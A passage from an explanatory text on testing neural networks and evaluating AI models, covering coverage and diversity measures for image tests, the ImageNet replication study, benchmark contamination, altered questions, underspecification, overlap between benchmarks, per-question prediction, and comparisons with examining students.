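3. **Cut the compressed space into intervals.** Each of the five remaining numbers gets four intervals, with about a quarter of all images expected in each.
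4. **Count combinations.** With single values there are 5 × 4 = 20 cases. The three images cover 11 of them, so coverage is 55%.

The five numbers correspond roughly to the five properties. When the researchers changed such numbers one at a time and had the autoencoder draw the result, the shape moved, grew, turned, or changed from an ellipse into a heart.

The training of the autoencoder makes the equal intervals possible. For an image $x$ and its compressed form $z$, training tries to maximise

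$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The left-hand term is high when the autoencoder rebuilds the image accurately. The other term is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, that grows as the compressed numbers depart from a standard bell curve. Because the numbers roughly follow that curve, the tester can divide it into quarters at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. A second filter uses the same curve to discard images whose numbers, taken together, are too extreme or too close to zero to be typical.

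An autoencoder can also work in reverse, producing images from numbers. Dola and colleagues chose two sets of five numbers that together filled the nine missing cases, and used the autoencoder to generate a new image from each set. Adding these images raised coverage of single values to 100%. Covering all pairs of values is harder, since there are 160 pairs and each image covers only ten.

In most experiments, the researchers used 20 intervals and counted triples. With six useful numbers per image, as in one of their autoencoders for handwritten digits, there are up to 160,000 triples. Byun and Rayadurgam had earlier proposed counting full combinations in a space of this kind, but some of the autoencoders in Dola's study would have about $10^{81}$ of them. Aghababaeyan and colleagues report that a related measure, Manifold Combination Coverage, exposed about as many wrong answers as the white-box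 measures its developers compared it with.

Experiments give good evidence that Input Distribution Coverage measures variety and not just the number of images. In one dSprites experiment, the test images had only the two smallest sizes and covered about 61% of triples. Adding about 12,000 images of a third size raised this to 71%, while adding about 221,000 more of the original two sizes instead raised it to only 63%. In 585 of 750 comparisons of this type, adding new kinds of image raised coverage more than adding a much larger number of familiar ones. The exception was rotation, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

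The evidence that higher coverage exposes more faults is much weaker than it looks. Dola and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of wrong answers on digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They divided the range of one of the compressed numbers into 20 intervals and built 20 test sets. The first set contained the images from the first interval, and each later set added the images from the next interval until all were included. Because each set contains the previous one, neither coverage nor the number of wrong answers can fall from one set to the next. The number of images would have given nearly the same correlation, so the experiment cannot show whether coverage identifies the better of two equally large test sets.

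In another of their experiments, which split the clothing images into two test sets, the set with higher coverage detected fewer mutants. The set with shirts, dresses and other garments had 37% coverage and detected 81% of the mutants, while the set with footwear and bags had 25% coverage and detected 92%. Among the digits, those leaning to the left detected every mutant, just as the full test set did, although their coverage was 36% instead of 59%. Dola and colleagues take this as a weakness of the mutants, which nobody had designed to be sensitive to variety. That is plausible, but the results also mean that higher coverage did not make these particular faults easier to find.

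A coverage figure also depends on the autoencoder, and two autoencoders can give the same images quite different scores. A tester can use the method to compare test sets, but a target such as 80% has no fixed meaning. The running time depends mostly on the filter for unrealistic images. The filter took over two hours for 10,000 digits, while the other steps took a few seconds. On CIFAR-10, a less accurate filter cut the total time from about three hours to 15 minutes.

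### Geometric diversity

Aghababaeyan and colleagues had a simpler idea, which was to measure directly how different the images in a test set are from each other. VGG-16 turns each image into a row of numbers, and the rows together form a table $V$. The geometric diversity of a test set $S$ is

$$G(S) = \det(V V^{T})$$

which is the squared volume of the box that has the images' rows as its edges. Suppose there are two images and only two features. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the "box" is a square with an area of 1, and $G$ is 1. If they are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), the images are nearly alike, the box is a thin sliver with an area of 0.1, and $G$ is 0.01. Two identical images have a diversity of zero, so the tester has to remove duplicates first. The score is also zero if there are more images than features.

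The researchers first checked whether three candidate diversity scores rose as a set of images became more varied. They took sets of 100 images of a single kind, such as deer, and gradually replaced some of them with trucks and other kinds, until a set contained up to ten kinds. Geometric diversity rose at every step, and a score based on the standard deviation of each feature mostly rose too. They dropped the third score, based on how much a file-compression program could shrink the set, because it barely changed and took about an hour per set.

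In the main experiment, geometric diversity correlated positively and significantly with faults in all 30 set-ups, while neuron coverage did so in two and the standard deviation in ten. Geometric diversity can be computed in seconds, without labels or the network under test.

The correlations were modest, however, ranging from 25% to 39% for the two digit networks, the clothing network and the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network. If diversity and the number of faults exposed both roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 30% means that the more diverse of two random test sets will expose more faults about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Random sets drawn from one collection don't differ much in diversity, so a set chosen to be as varied as possible might have a larger advantage, but this experiment did not test that.

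The result may also be circular, because the features for both the diversity score and the fault clusters came from VGG-16, and a varied set of images tends to fall into more clusters of any kind. To test for this, the researchers clustered all the test images for two of the networks, including the ones the network got right. The number of these clusters in a test set had no significant positive correlation with the number of faults. This is reassuring, but finding the fault clusters with features from a different network would be a more direct check.

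In a preliminary trial, Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted individual wrong answers instead of clusters and found no significant correlation with either diversity or coverage. The case for geometric diversity therefore depends on accepting the clusters as faults. It makes sense that a more varied test set would reveal more clusters without producing more wrong answers, because it contains fewer near-copies of the same mistake. This is useful even if the total number of mistakes stays the same.

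The choice of measure can also change which of two test sets counts as more varied. An adversarial example looks like the original input to a person but produces quite different activity in the network. Kim and colleagues found that, by one measure based on clustering, 40 well-chosen images were enough to represent all the variety in the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10.

### Faults outside the collection

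The image experiments mostly used test images from the same collections as the training images. Even a perfect correlation between coverage and faults found would therefore apply to faults on images from those collections, not to faults on new kinds of input.

Like CIT4DNN, Input Distribution Coverage cannot learn properties that are missing from the training data, and its filter can make this worse. If Pomerleau had applied the method to his pictures of grassy roads, the filter might well have discarded a picture of the bridge as unrealistic. The filter is still useful because automatically generated tests include many meaningless images that would inflate the score, but testers would benefit from checking the discarded images for anything that could really occur.

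Geometric diversity does not have the same limitation, because it uses features that VGG-16 learned from a much broader collection of images. A picture of a bridge would probably differ enough from the pictures of grassy roads to raise the score, but someone would still have to take it.

Most of the networks were also small, and some were unusually inaccurate. The LeNet-5 that Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested misclassified about 12% of handwritten digits, while a network of the same design in the study by Dola and colleagues misclassified 1.5%. Frequent errors make experiments easier because they form clusters, but developers have usually fixed them by the time a system is ready for release. Dola and colleagues also tested large ImageNet classifiers, though they shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels for the autoencoder. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested geometric diversity only on images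 and left text and sound to later work.

Kim and colleagues recommend comparing coverage measures on real faults that developers have encountered, but note that no comprehensive collection of such faults exists yet. Until then, the best-supported use of these scores is to avoid redundant tests. A carmaker with a million unlabelled video frames and the budget to label a thousand could use geometric diversity to avoid paying to label 50 nearly identical pictures of the same pedestrian.

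## Whether a test score predicts answers to new questions

However a developer chooses the test inputs, the result is usually a single score. If a company says its image classifier is 83% accurate, customers take that as a forecast of its accuracy on pictures it has never seen. Researchers have checked such forecasts directly by testing systems again on new questions of the same kind, altered versions of the old ones, and entirely different tasks. Scores can change a good deal even on new questions of the same kind, but the ranking of the systems usually changes less.

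### A second ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use as a benchmark, a published test for comparing image classifiers. By 2019, researchers had been tuning classifiers against the same test photographs for almost a decade, and many suspected that the scores would not hold for new photographs.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the procedure used to build the original ImageNet test set. They collected photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals and showed them in grids of 48 to paid online workers, who picked out those containing a given object, such as a goldfish. They used these selections to build a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They also made a new set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The table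 shows some of the classifiers they tested.

| Benchmark | Classifier | Original score | New score | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |

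With 10,000 photographs, chance accounts for about one percentage point either way, so it cannot explain a loss of 11. Tuning doesn't explain it well either. If developers had mainly been fitting their classifiers to the old photographs, improvements on the old test would have brought smaller improvements on the new one. On ImageNet, the scores instead followed the line

$$\text{new score} = 1.11 \times \text{original score} - 20.2\%$$

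so two classifiers that were ten points apart on the old test were about 11 points apart on the new one. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. Recht and colleagues note that tuning could still have raised every score by a similar amount, which this comparison would not reveal.

The researchers suspected that the new photographs were slightly harder, so they made two more test sets to see how much this mattered. They knew what share of the workers had picked each photograph, which is a rough measure of how clearly it shows its subject. They drew all three sets from the same pool and removed wrongly labelled photographs by hand.

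| How they chose the photographs | Average share of workers who picked each one | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked it | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten clearest in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The scores differ by 14 points between the first row and the last, which is about the range of scores across nearly all the neural networks in the study, which spanned years of progress. A score such as 83% therefore depends heavily on how clear the photographs had to be for inclusion in the test.

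Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why the ranking nevertheless held. Suppose that each classifier has a skill $s$, each photograph has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score is

$$\text{score} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

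where $\Phi$ is the function that gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a value. With $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, a classifier of skill 1 scores 76% and one of skill 0.5 scores 64%. If $\mu$ rises to 0.5, the scores drop to 64% and 50%, but the order is the same and the gap is slightly wider. The ranking holds because the model gives each classifier only one skill. If one classifier were better at birds and another at tools, a test with more tools could reverse their order.

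Much of the drop on ImageNet turned out to come from the way the researchers had matched the photographs. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so the share who picked it was noisy. The makers of ImageNet had already thrown out most unclear photographs, while the Flickr pool still contained many. When eight out of ten workers picked a photograph, chance was therefore more likely to have raised that share if the photograph came from Flickr than if it came from ImageNet.

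Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with two-headed ones. If you flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that came up heads each time, the two groups have identical records, but only the two-headed coins are certain to come up heads on the next flip. When the researchers had 40 new workers judge each photograph, the average share was 85.2% for the original test and 80.7% for the new one. They estimated that the bias accounted for all but 3.6 of the 11.7 points they had set out to explain. So the classifiers handled new photographs better than the first study suggested, at least when the new photographs were as clear as the original ones.

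### Contamination

Developers train language models on much of the public web, where people post benchmark questions and often the answers too. The presence of test questions, or close copies, in the training data is called contamination, a problem that hardly affected the ImageNet comparison. A model that has memorised the answers can get a high score that is weak evidence of how well it will answer new questions, so the 3/n rule no longer applies.

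A developer can search the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test. This finds exact copies but misses translations and paraphrases, and outsiders usually can't do it because companies rarely publish their training data. An outsider can give the model the first half of a test question and see if it produces the rest word for word, or compare its scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. This comparison requires questions of equal difficulty, which is hard to guarantee, as the ImageNet experiment showed.

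Writing new questions is the most direct check. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level word problems. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, and scores tended to fall more for models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text. Many leading models of the time scored only slightly lower.

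Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that six models, on average, correctly answered 61.5% of the original questions, 56.4% of paraphrased versions and 54.5% of versions that referred to things indirectly. The results varied widely between models. GPT-4o scored 58.8% on the originals and 59.4% on the indirect versions, while Qwen3-235B, the best model on the originals, fell from 83.3% to 68.7%. The paper interprets this as a sign that Qwen relied on familiar wording. That may be right, but an indirect question can also be harder in itself, because the model must first work out, for example, that "the city with the Eiffel Tower" means Paris.

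### The same questions, altered

Take the problem "Maya buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 9. How many are left?" The answer is 39. If the tester changes Maya to Tom and the numbers to 7, 15 and 8, the answer becomes 97, but the method is the same. A program can write hundreds of such versions and calculate the answers.

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on variants of 100 GSM8K problems, using templates to change the names and numbers. Changing the numbers affected accuracy much more than changing the names, which had fairly little effect. Adding a sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer lowered some scores by as much as 65%. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists such results among the reasons to doubt that a high score on arithmetic problems shows a general ability to do arithmetic.

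As with ImageNet, the ranking of models is often more stable than the scores. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared 34 models on original and paraphrased questions and found that their scores changed but their order stayed largely the same. Models tended to do better on the original wording of older benchmarks, as expected if test questions had leaked into their training data, but the trend was not statistically significant.

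There are exceptions among models that are close together. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations need a theory of capability, describes tests of seven small models with 20 variations of each question. On one of the eight benchmarks, two models beat larger ones from the same families on the original questions but lost to them on the altered ones.

### Humanity's First Exam

Leading models now get most elementary questions right, so testers have to look harder for failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, combined altered questions with repeated tries. Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

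The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). To pass a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly on each of four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers.

The five best of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but passed only 86% of the families on average. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4%. When one success in four tries was enough, all five passed every family, so they could solve the problems but did not always do so. The weakest model passed fewer than a fifth of families under the strict rule.

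A drop from 97% to 86% is smaller than random errors would produce. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each answer would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The errors must therefore cluster in certain families, which helps a developer who wants to fix them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. These results are less worrying for the airline, whose classifier handles written messages, than for a company whose model reads photographs of damaged luggage.

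A user who asks random easy questions should see fewer errors than these percentages suggest. When Kelly and colleagues wrote the original questions in May and June 2026, they kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to an ordinary person. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it raises the error rate. The families still give a fair picture of how much a single try can overstate reliability on questions of this kind.

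### Equal scores, different networks

An altered question can also reveal a difference between two networks that scored the same on the original test. Suppose the post office trains its digit network twice on the same images, changing only the random starting weights, and both networks score 99%. One may have learned to recognise a 7 mainly by its top bar and the other by its slanted stem. Nearly all the 7s in the test have both features, so the scores don't reveal this difference. If a new scanner cuts off the top of each image, the first network may do much worse than the second.

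D'Amour and colleagues use the term "underspecification" to mean that the training data and the test do not determine which of several solutions a network will learn. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), they trained networks that did equally well on the ordinary test, then gave them stress tests, which vary some property that matters in use. Even networks that differed only in their random starting point got different results on the stress tests. Some got worse by more than others, so the stress tests were not simply harder than the ordinary test.

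A single line relating accuracy on the old ImageNet photographs to accuracy on the new ones fitted classifiers of very different designs. Recht and colleagues had tried to keep everything about the two test sets the same, so any solution that worked on the old photographs mostly worked on the new ones. Stress tests, by contrast, deliberately break a connection that held in the training data, such as the one between grass and the edge of the road in Pomerleau's training images.

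*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way to look for the problem by training a series of models that do about equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. The more such models a developer can train, the less the familiar data determines how a model will behave on other data. The paper warns that good results on one set of unfamiliar data may also be accidental, so a network that passes the test with the cropped sevens might still be unable to read crossed ones.

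D'Amour and colleagues also found that developers can often require the desired behaviour without lowering the ordinary score. The post office could train ten networks, try each on cropped and crossed digits, and choose the one that reads them best.

### From one benchmark to another

People rarely buy a model to answer benchmark questions, so it is more useful to predict how well it will do on other tasks. A benchmark score alone is a poor guide to this. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 on four benchmarks that supposedly test mathematical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on an easy set of olympiad problems, 59.1% on GPQA, a set of science questions, and 13.3% on hard olympiad problems.

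Part of the difference is due to difficulty, but GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge. The model did slightly worse on GPQA than on the easy olympiad problems, even though GPQA requires less reasoning. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

Scores on several benchmarks together help predict which models will do well on another. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) examines 44 recent systems from a large public table of scores. For pairs of systems, scores on other benchmarks predicted which would do better on a new one in 83% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

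*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports much weaker agreement between tests of common sense and eight practical tasks. A model's rank typically changed by six or seven places between a benchmark and a task, and the top three on a benchmark were mostly not the top three on a task. This is a reason not to choose a model by one benchmark, though the result may not hold for current models because many of those tested were older and smaller.

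Benchmarks predict each other largely because models that do well on one tend to do well on others. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, measures this overlap. The method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. For every pair of columns, Wang calculates the correlation $r$, where 1 means perfect agreement. The effective number of dimensions of $k$ benchmarks is then equivalent to

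$$d = \frac{k^2}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} r_{ij}^2}$$

where the sum includes each benchmark's correlation of 1 with itself. If two benchmarks are unrelated, $d$ is 4/2 = 2. If they agree perfectly, $d$ is 4/4 = 1, and the second adds nothing. With a correlation of 0.8, $d$ is about 1.2.

| Benchmarks | Models | $d$, all models | $d$, higher-scoring half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 6 benchmarks | 458 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
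| Extended version, 12 benchmarks | 295 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| LiveBench, 7 benchmarks | 37 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

A more varied collection of 31 benchmarks, including coding, images and writing, had 7.1 effective dimensions across 49 leading models. So adding benchmarks provides much less information than it would if each one measured something separate.

Different traits can be strongly correlated, so models may have more than two to seven abilities. Among children aged five to fifteen, for example, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Differences in size have a similar effect among language models. Leaving out the weakest models reduces the variation in size and lowers the correlations, which is probably one reason why $d$ is higher in the last column. Random error and contamination of a single benchmark also lower the correlations and so raise $d$, although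 neither is an ability. Wang therefore describes $d$ as a property of the group of models tested.

Wang divided the 12 benchmarks at random into two sets of six, 500 times, and compared the model rankings they produced. In 92% of the divisions, a different model came first in each set, and on average nearly three of the top five models changed. Which model ranks first therefore often depends on which benchmarks someone happened to choose. This does not mean that strong and weak models are hard to tell apart, because the leading models were almost tied to begin with.

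Wang also calculates how different two models could be while getting the same scores, but those figures are too high. For the first leaderboard in the table he gives a distance of 21.2 units, although the theorem behind it assumes that all ability profiles fit in a ball about 10 units across.

### Separating ability from size

Kearns, in a master's thesis at Oxford, tries to separate a model's abilities from its size. In his statistical model, a score (rescaled to turn an S-shaped curve into a straight line) is a weighted sum of several abilities plus measurement error, and each ability depends partly on size:

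$$\text{rescaled score} = \sum_k L_k A_k + \text{error}, \qquad A_k = w_k \log n + \text{remainder}$$

Here $n$ is the number of weights in the language model, $A_k$ is its level of ability $k$, and $L_k$ is how much the task depends on that ability. Researchers calculate the abilities from the pattern of scores instead of choosing them in advance, then look at which tasks depend on each.

Kearns used scores on 19 reasoning tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after he allowed for model size, so size explains only part of the correlation. In a conventional analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In Kearns's model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. He attributes this more even split to the way his model treats size, but a version that rescaled the scores but left out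 size gave nearly the same split, so the rescaling seems to have caused most of the change.

To test prediction, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. He used the lower-scoring 80% of models to learn how the missing task depended on those abilities, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method that also uses scores on other tasks and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. The advantage over the earlier method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one task. The large gap between both methods and size alone is more useful, because it shows that scores on other tasks contain information that size does not.

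### Predicting a single answer

A user with one question wants to know whether the model will answer it correctly. An overall score of 80% gives the same forecast for every question, so the user cannot use it to tell which questions the model is likely to get right and which it is likely to get wrong.

Examiners have long used item response models for this purpose. They resemble Recht's model of skill and difficulty, and a common version gives the chance of a correct answer as

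$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the ability of whoever answers, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates weak from strong. If $a$ is 1 and ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is two units higher, it is 88%. The drawback is that testers normally estimate $b$ from the answers of many people or systems, so they don't know it for a question nobody has answered yet.

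Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) estimated a question's demands from its text in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, an earlier version of their work. They wrote 18 scales, each with levels from 0 to "5 or above", for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and understanding what other people think. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might be level 4 for understanding other people and level 0 for arithmetic. Other scales measure how much material a question contains and how unusual it is, since a familiar question may be in the training data. A separate rating shows how hard the answer is to guess.

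GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, and its ratings agreed well with those of a panel of five people. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability profile shows the level on each scale at which its success rate falls off. The researchers also trained a separate program for each model that uses a question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering it correctly.

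The predictions were scored by how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Basis of the prediction | Questions from familiar tasks | Tasks left out of training | Benchmarks left out of training |
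|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the scales | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The three methods perform similarly on familiar tasks. The word summary fails on new benchmarks, probably because it has learned which topics were associated with failure in the old ones. The ratings work best on new benchmarks, and the predicted chances are also about right on average. Some of the success must come from telling easy tasks from hard ones, which is simpler than predicting which of two similar problems a model will miss.

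The predictions worsened most for models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the figure dropped from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it dropped from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think the main reason is that the collection has too few very hard questions and leaves many combinations of demands untested. They expect more varied questions to help. Current models are stronger than o1, so they would fail even fewer of the questions in a collection from that time.

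*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* also finds single questions harder to predict than whole systems. On four of five large benchmarks, estimates by Anthropic's Claude Opus explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems' scores. Its ratings of the questions explained only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using their predictions to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, or to hold back questions a model will probably get wrong. An airline could use these predictions to pass difficult messages to its staff. But if the messages were as unfamiliar as a new benchmark and the model were as hard to predict as o1, the program would rate a right answer as riskier than a wrong one in nearly three out of ten such pairs.

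## The comparison with examining students

A chemistry teacher can't see what a pupil has learned by looking inside the pupil's brain, so she sets perhaps 40 questions from across the year's work and marks the answers. A university then relies on the result. Hardly anyone thinks this is reckless, although a brain is at least as hard to read as a neural network. If 40 answers are good evidence about a pupil, demanding far more evidence about a machine seems to be a double standard. Developers often give language models the same examinations that pupils take.

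Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, used the comparison with examining students to defend judging machines by their answers. Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon, had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of what it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that examiners already use questions to find out whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He meant the oral examination, in which each question can build on the last answer.

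In Turing's invented example, the candidate's sonnet begins by comparing someone to a summer's day, and the examiner asks if a spring day would do as well. The candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that a winter's day would scan, but the candidate objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner says that Christmas is a winter's day, the candidate explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Someone who had memorised a commentary on the poem might be able to answer the first question, but few commentaries contain an answer to the one about Christmas.

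Turing also expected people to teach machines instead of programming every step. He thought the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" but could still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent, which describes today's developers fairly well.

In the same paper, however, Turing describes a short program he had written for the computer at Manchester, which answered any 16-digit number with another number. He defied anyone to study its replies and then predict the reply to a number they had not tried. Asking more questions would not help, as with Srivastava's network whose bad inputs follow no pattern. An examination therefore works only if a pupil's answers are related in some regular way to the answers they would give to other questions.

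### How examiners cover a syllabus

An examiner often starts with a grid. The rows are the topics of the course, and the columns are what pupils should be able to do with them, such as recall a fact, explain it or apply it to a new case. Each cell gets questions in proportion to its share of the teaching. A software tester does much the same when they divide inputs into groups and test each group in proportion to its size.

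Suppose a course has ten equal topics, and a pupil has mastered seven and learned nothing about the other three. On a paper with four questions from each topic, the pupil scores exactly 70%. If the examiner instead drew 40 questions at random from the whole course, the score would typically be off by

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{40}} \approx 0.07$$

or 7 percentage points, so about a third of such pupils would score below 63% or above 77%. And if the examiner set questions only on the seven topics the pupil knows, the score would be 100%. Psychologists say that a test has content validity if its questions represent every important part of what it should measure.

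Many benchmarks for language models have no such plan. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. It has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so law counts nearly six times as much as chemistry in a simple average. Nobody has argued that law is six times as good an indicator of general ability.

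For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), the most thorough survey of such tests, Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. In about 55% of the benchmarks, at least some questions were chosen deliberately from within a defined range, which is the closest equivalent to an examiner's grid. Only 17% used any random sampling, and 12% consisted entirely of questions that were easy to get. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately.

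Reusing human examinations also brings in choices that made sense for people. Bean and colleagues mention the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its organisers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a language model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. This is not a concern with a pupil, who can solve the same problem with harder numbers by using a calculator.

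A program that marks the answers can cause further errors that a teacher would not make. *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a benchmark whose marking program accepted "$5" but rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". Such faults in the test oracle can change a ranking. DeepSeek-R1 was third from the bottom among the models compared before researchers revised a set of flawed benchmarks, and it ranked higher afterwards.

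### Why a few questions are enough for people

Even a well-planned exam contains only a tiny fraction of the questions an examiner could ask. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is usually enough. People could in theory misunderstand a concept in very many ways, but only a few of these misunderstandings occur, and they lead to regular mistakes. A pupil who thinks that the three lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

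Suppose a teacher knows from experience that each of her pupils has one of four ideas of what a haiku is. She shows them two poems and asks whether each is a haiku.

| The pupil's idea of a haiku | Poem A: 5-7-5, unrhymed | Poem B: 5-8-5, unrhymed |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | yes | no |
| 5, 8 and 5 syllables | no | yes |
| any three short lines | yes | yes |
| 5, 7 and 5 syllables, with a rhyme | no | no |

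Only a pupil with the correct idea answers "yes" to the first poem and "no" to the second. A pupil who accepts any three short lines gets only the first one right, and a pupil who expects a rhyme gets only the second one right, so the teacher needs both poems.

To make this exact, let $X$ be everything that someone might have to judge, such as all possible short poems. An interpretation $f$ gives each item in $X$ a 1 if it counts as an example of the concept and a 0 if it doesn't. Write $f^*$ for the correct interpretation and $F_h$ for the set of interpretations that people actually have. Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone set $S$ as a smallest set of items for which

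$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x)=f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

So a person who judges every item in the keystone set correctly must have the correct interpretation. Poems A and B are a keystone set for the four ideas in the table.

The argument relies heavily on $F_h$ being small. With 100 poems there are $2^{100}$ possible interpretations, because each poem can get a yes or a no. Two correct answers still leave $2^{98}$ of them possible. If all of these could occur, the teacher would have to ask about every poem.

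Let $F_l$ be the set of interpretations that language models can have. Mancoridis and colleagues show that keystone questions are a valid test of understanding for these models if $F_l = F_h$. It is enough that every interpretation in $F_l$ is also in $F_h$. Suppose a model judges correctly whether a poem is a haiku, except that it answers "yes" for any poem that mentions a city. If poems A and B mention no city, the model passes. No pupil has this idea of a haiku, so no teacher would think of testing for it. Similarly, nobody thought of testing Pomerleau's road-following network for its dependence on grass.

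Mancoridis and colleagues call such a result potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that supposedly hid the poverty of the Russian countryside. They point out that ordinary sampling statistics still apply, so a model that gets 95% of a random sample of examination questions right should get about 95% of other questions from the same source right. The doubt is whether the model can also do other tasks, such as writing a haiku, that an examiner would trust a human candidate with the same score to do.

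### Correct definitions, wrong examples

To measure how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone, since they would trust a person who can clearly define a haiku to have understood it. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The 32 concepts were 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task:

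- **classifying:** deciding whether something is an example of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme)
- **generating:** writing an example under extra conditions, for instance that it involves friendship, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity"
- **editing:** changing an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it, for instance by completing a haiku with missing words

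The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for generating and editing. The researchers doubled the error rate for classifying so that 1 would mean "no better than guessing", since a model that guesses gets half of the yes-or-no questions wrong. The models therefore misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. The rates for generating and editing were not doubled.

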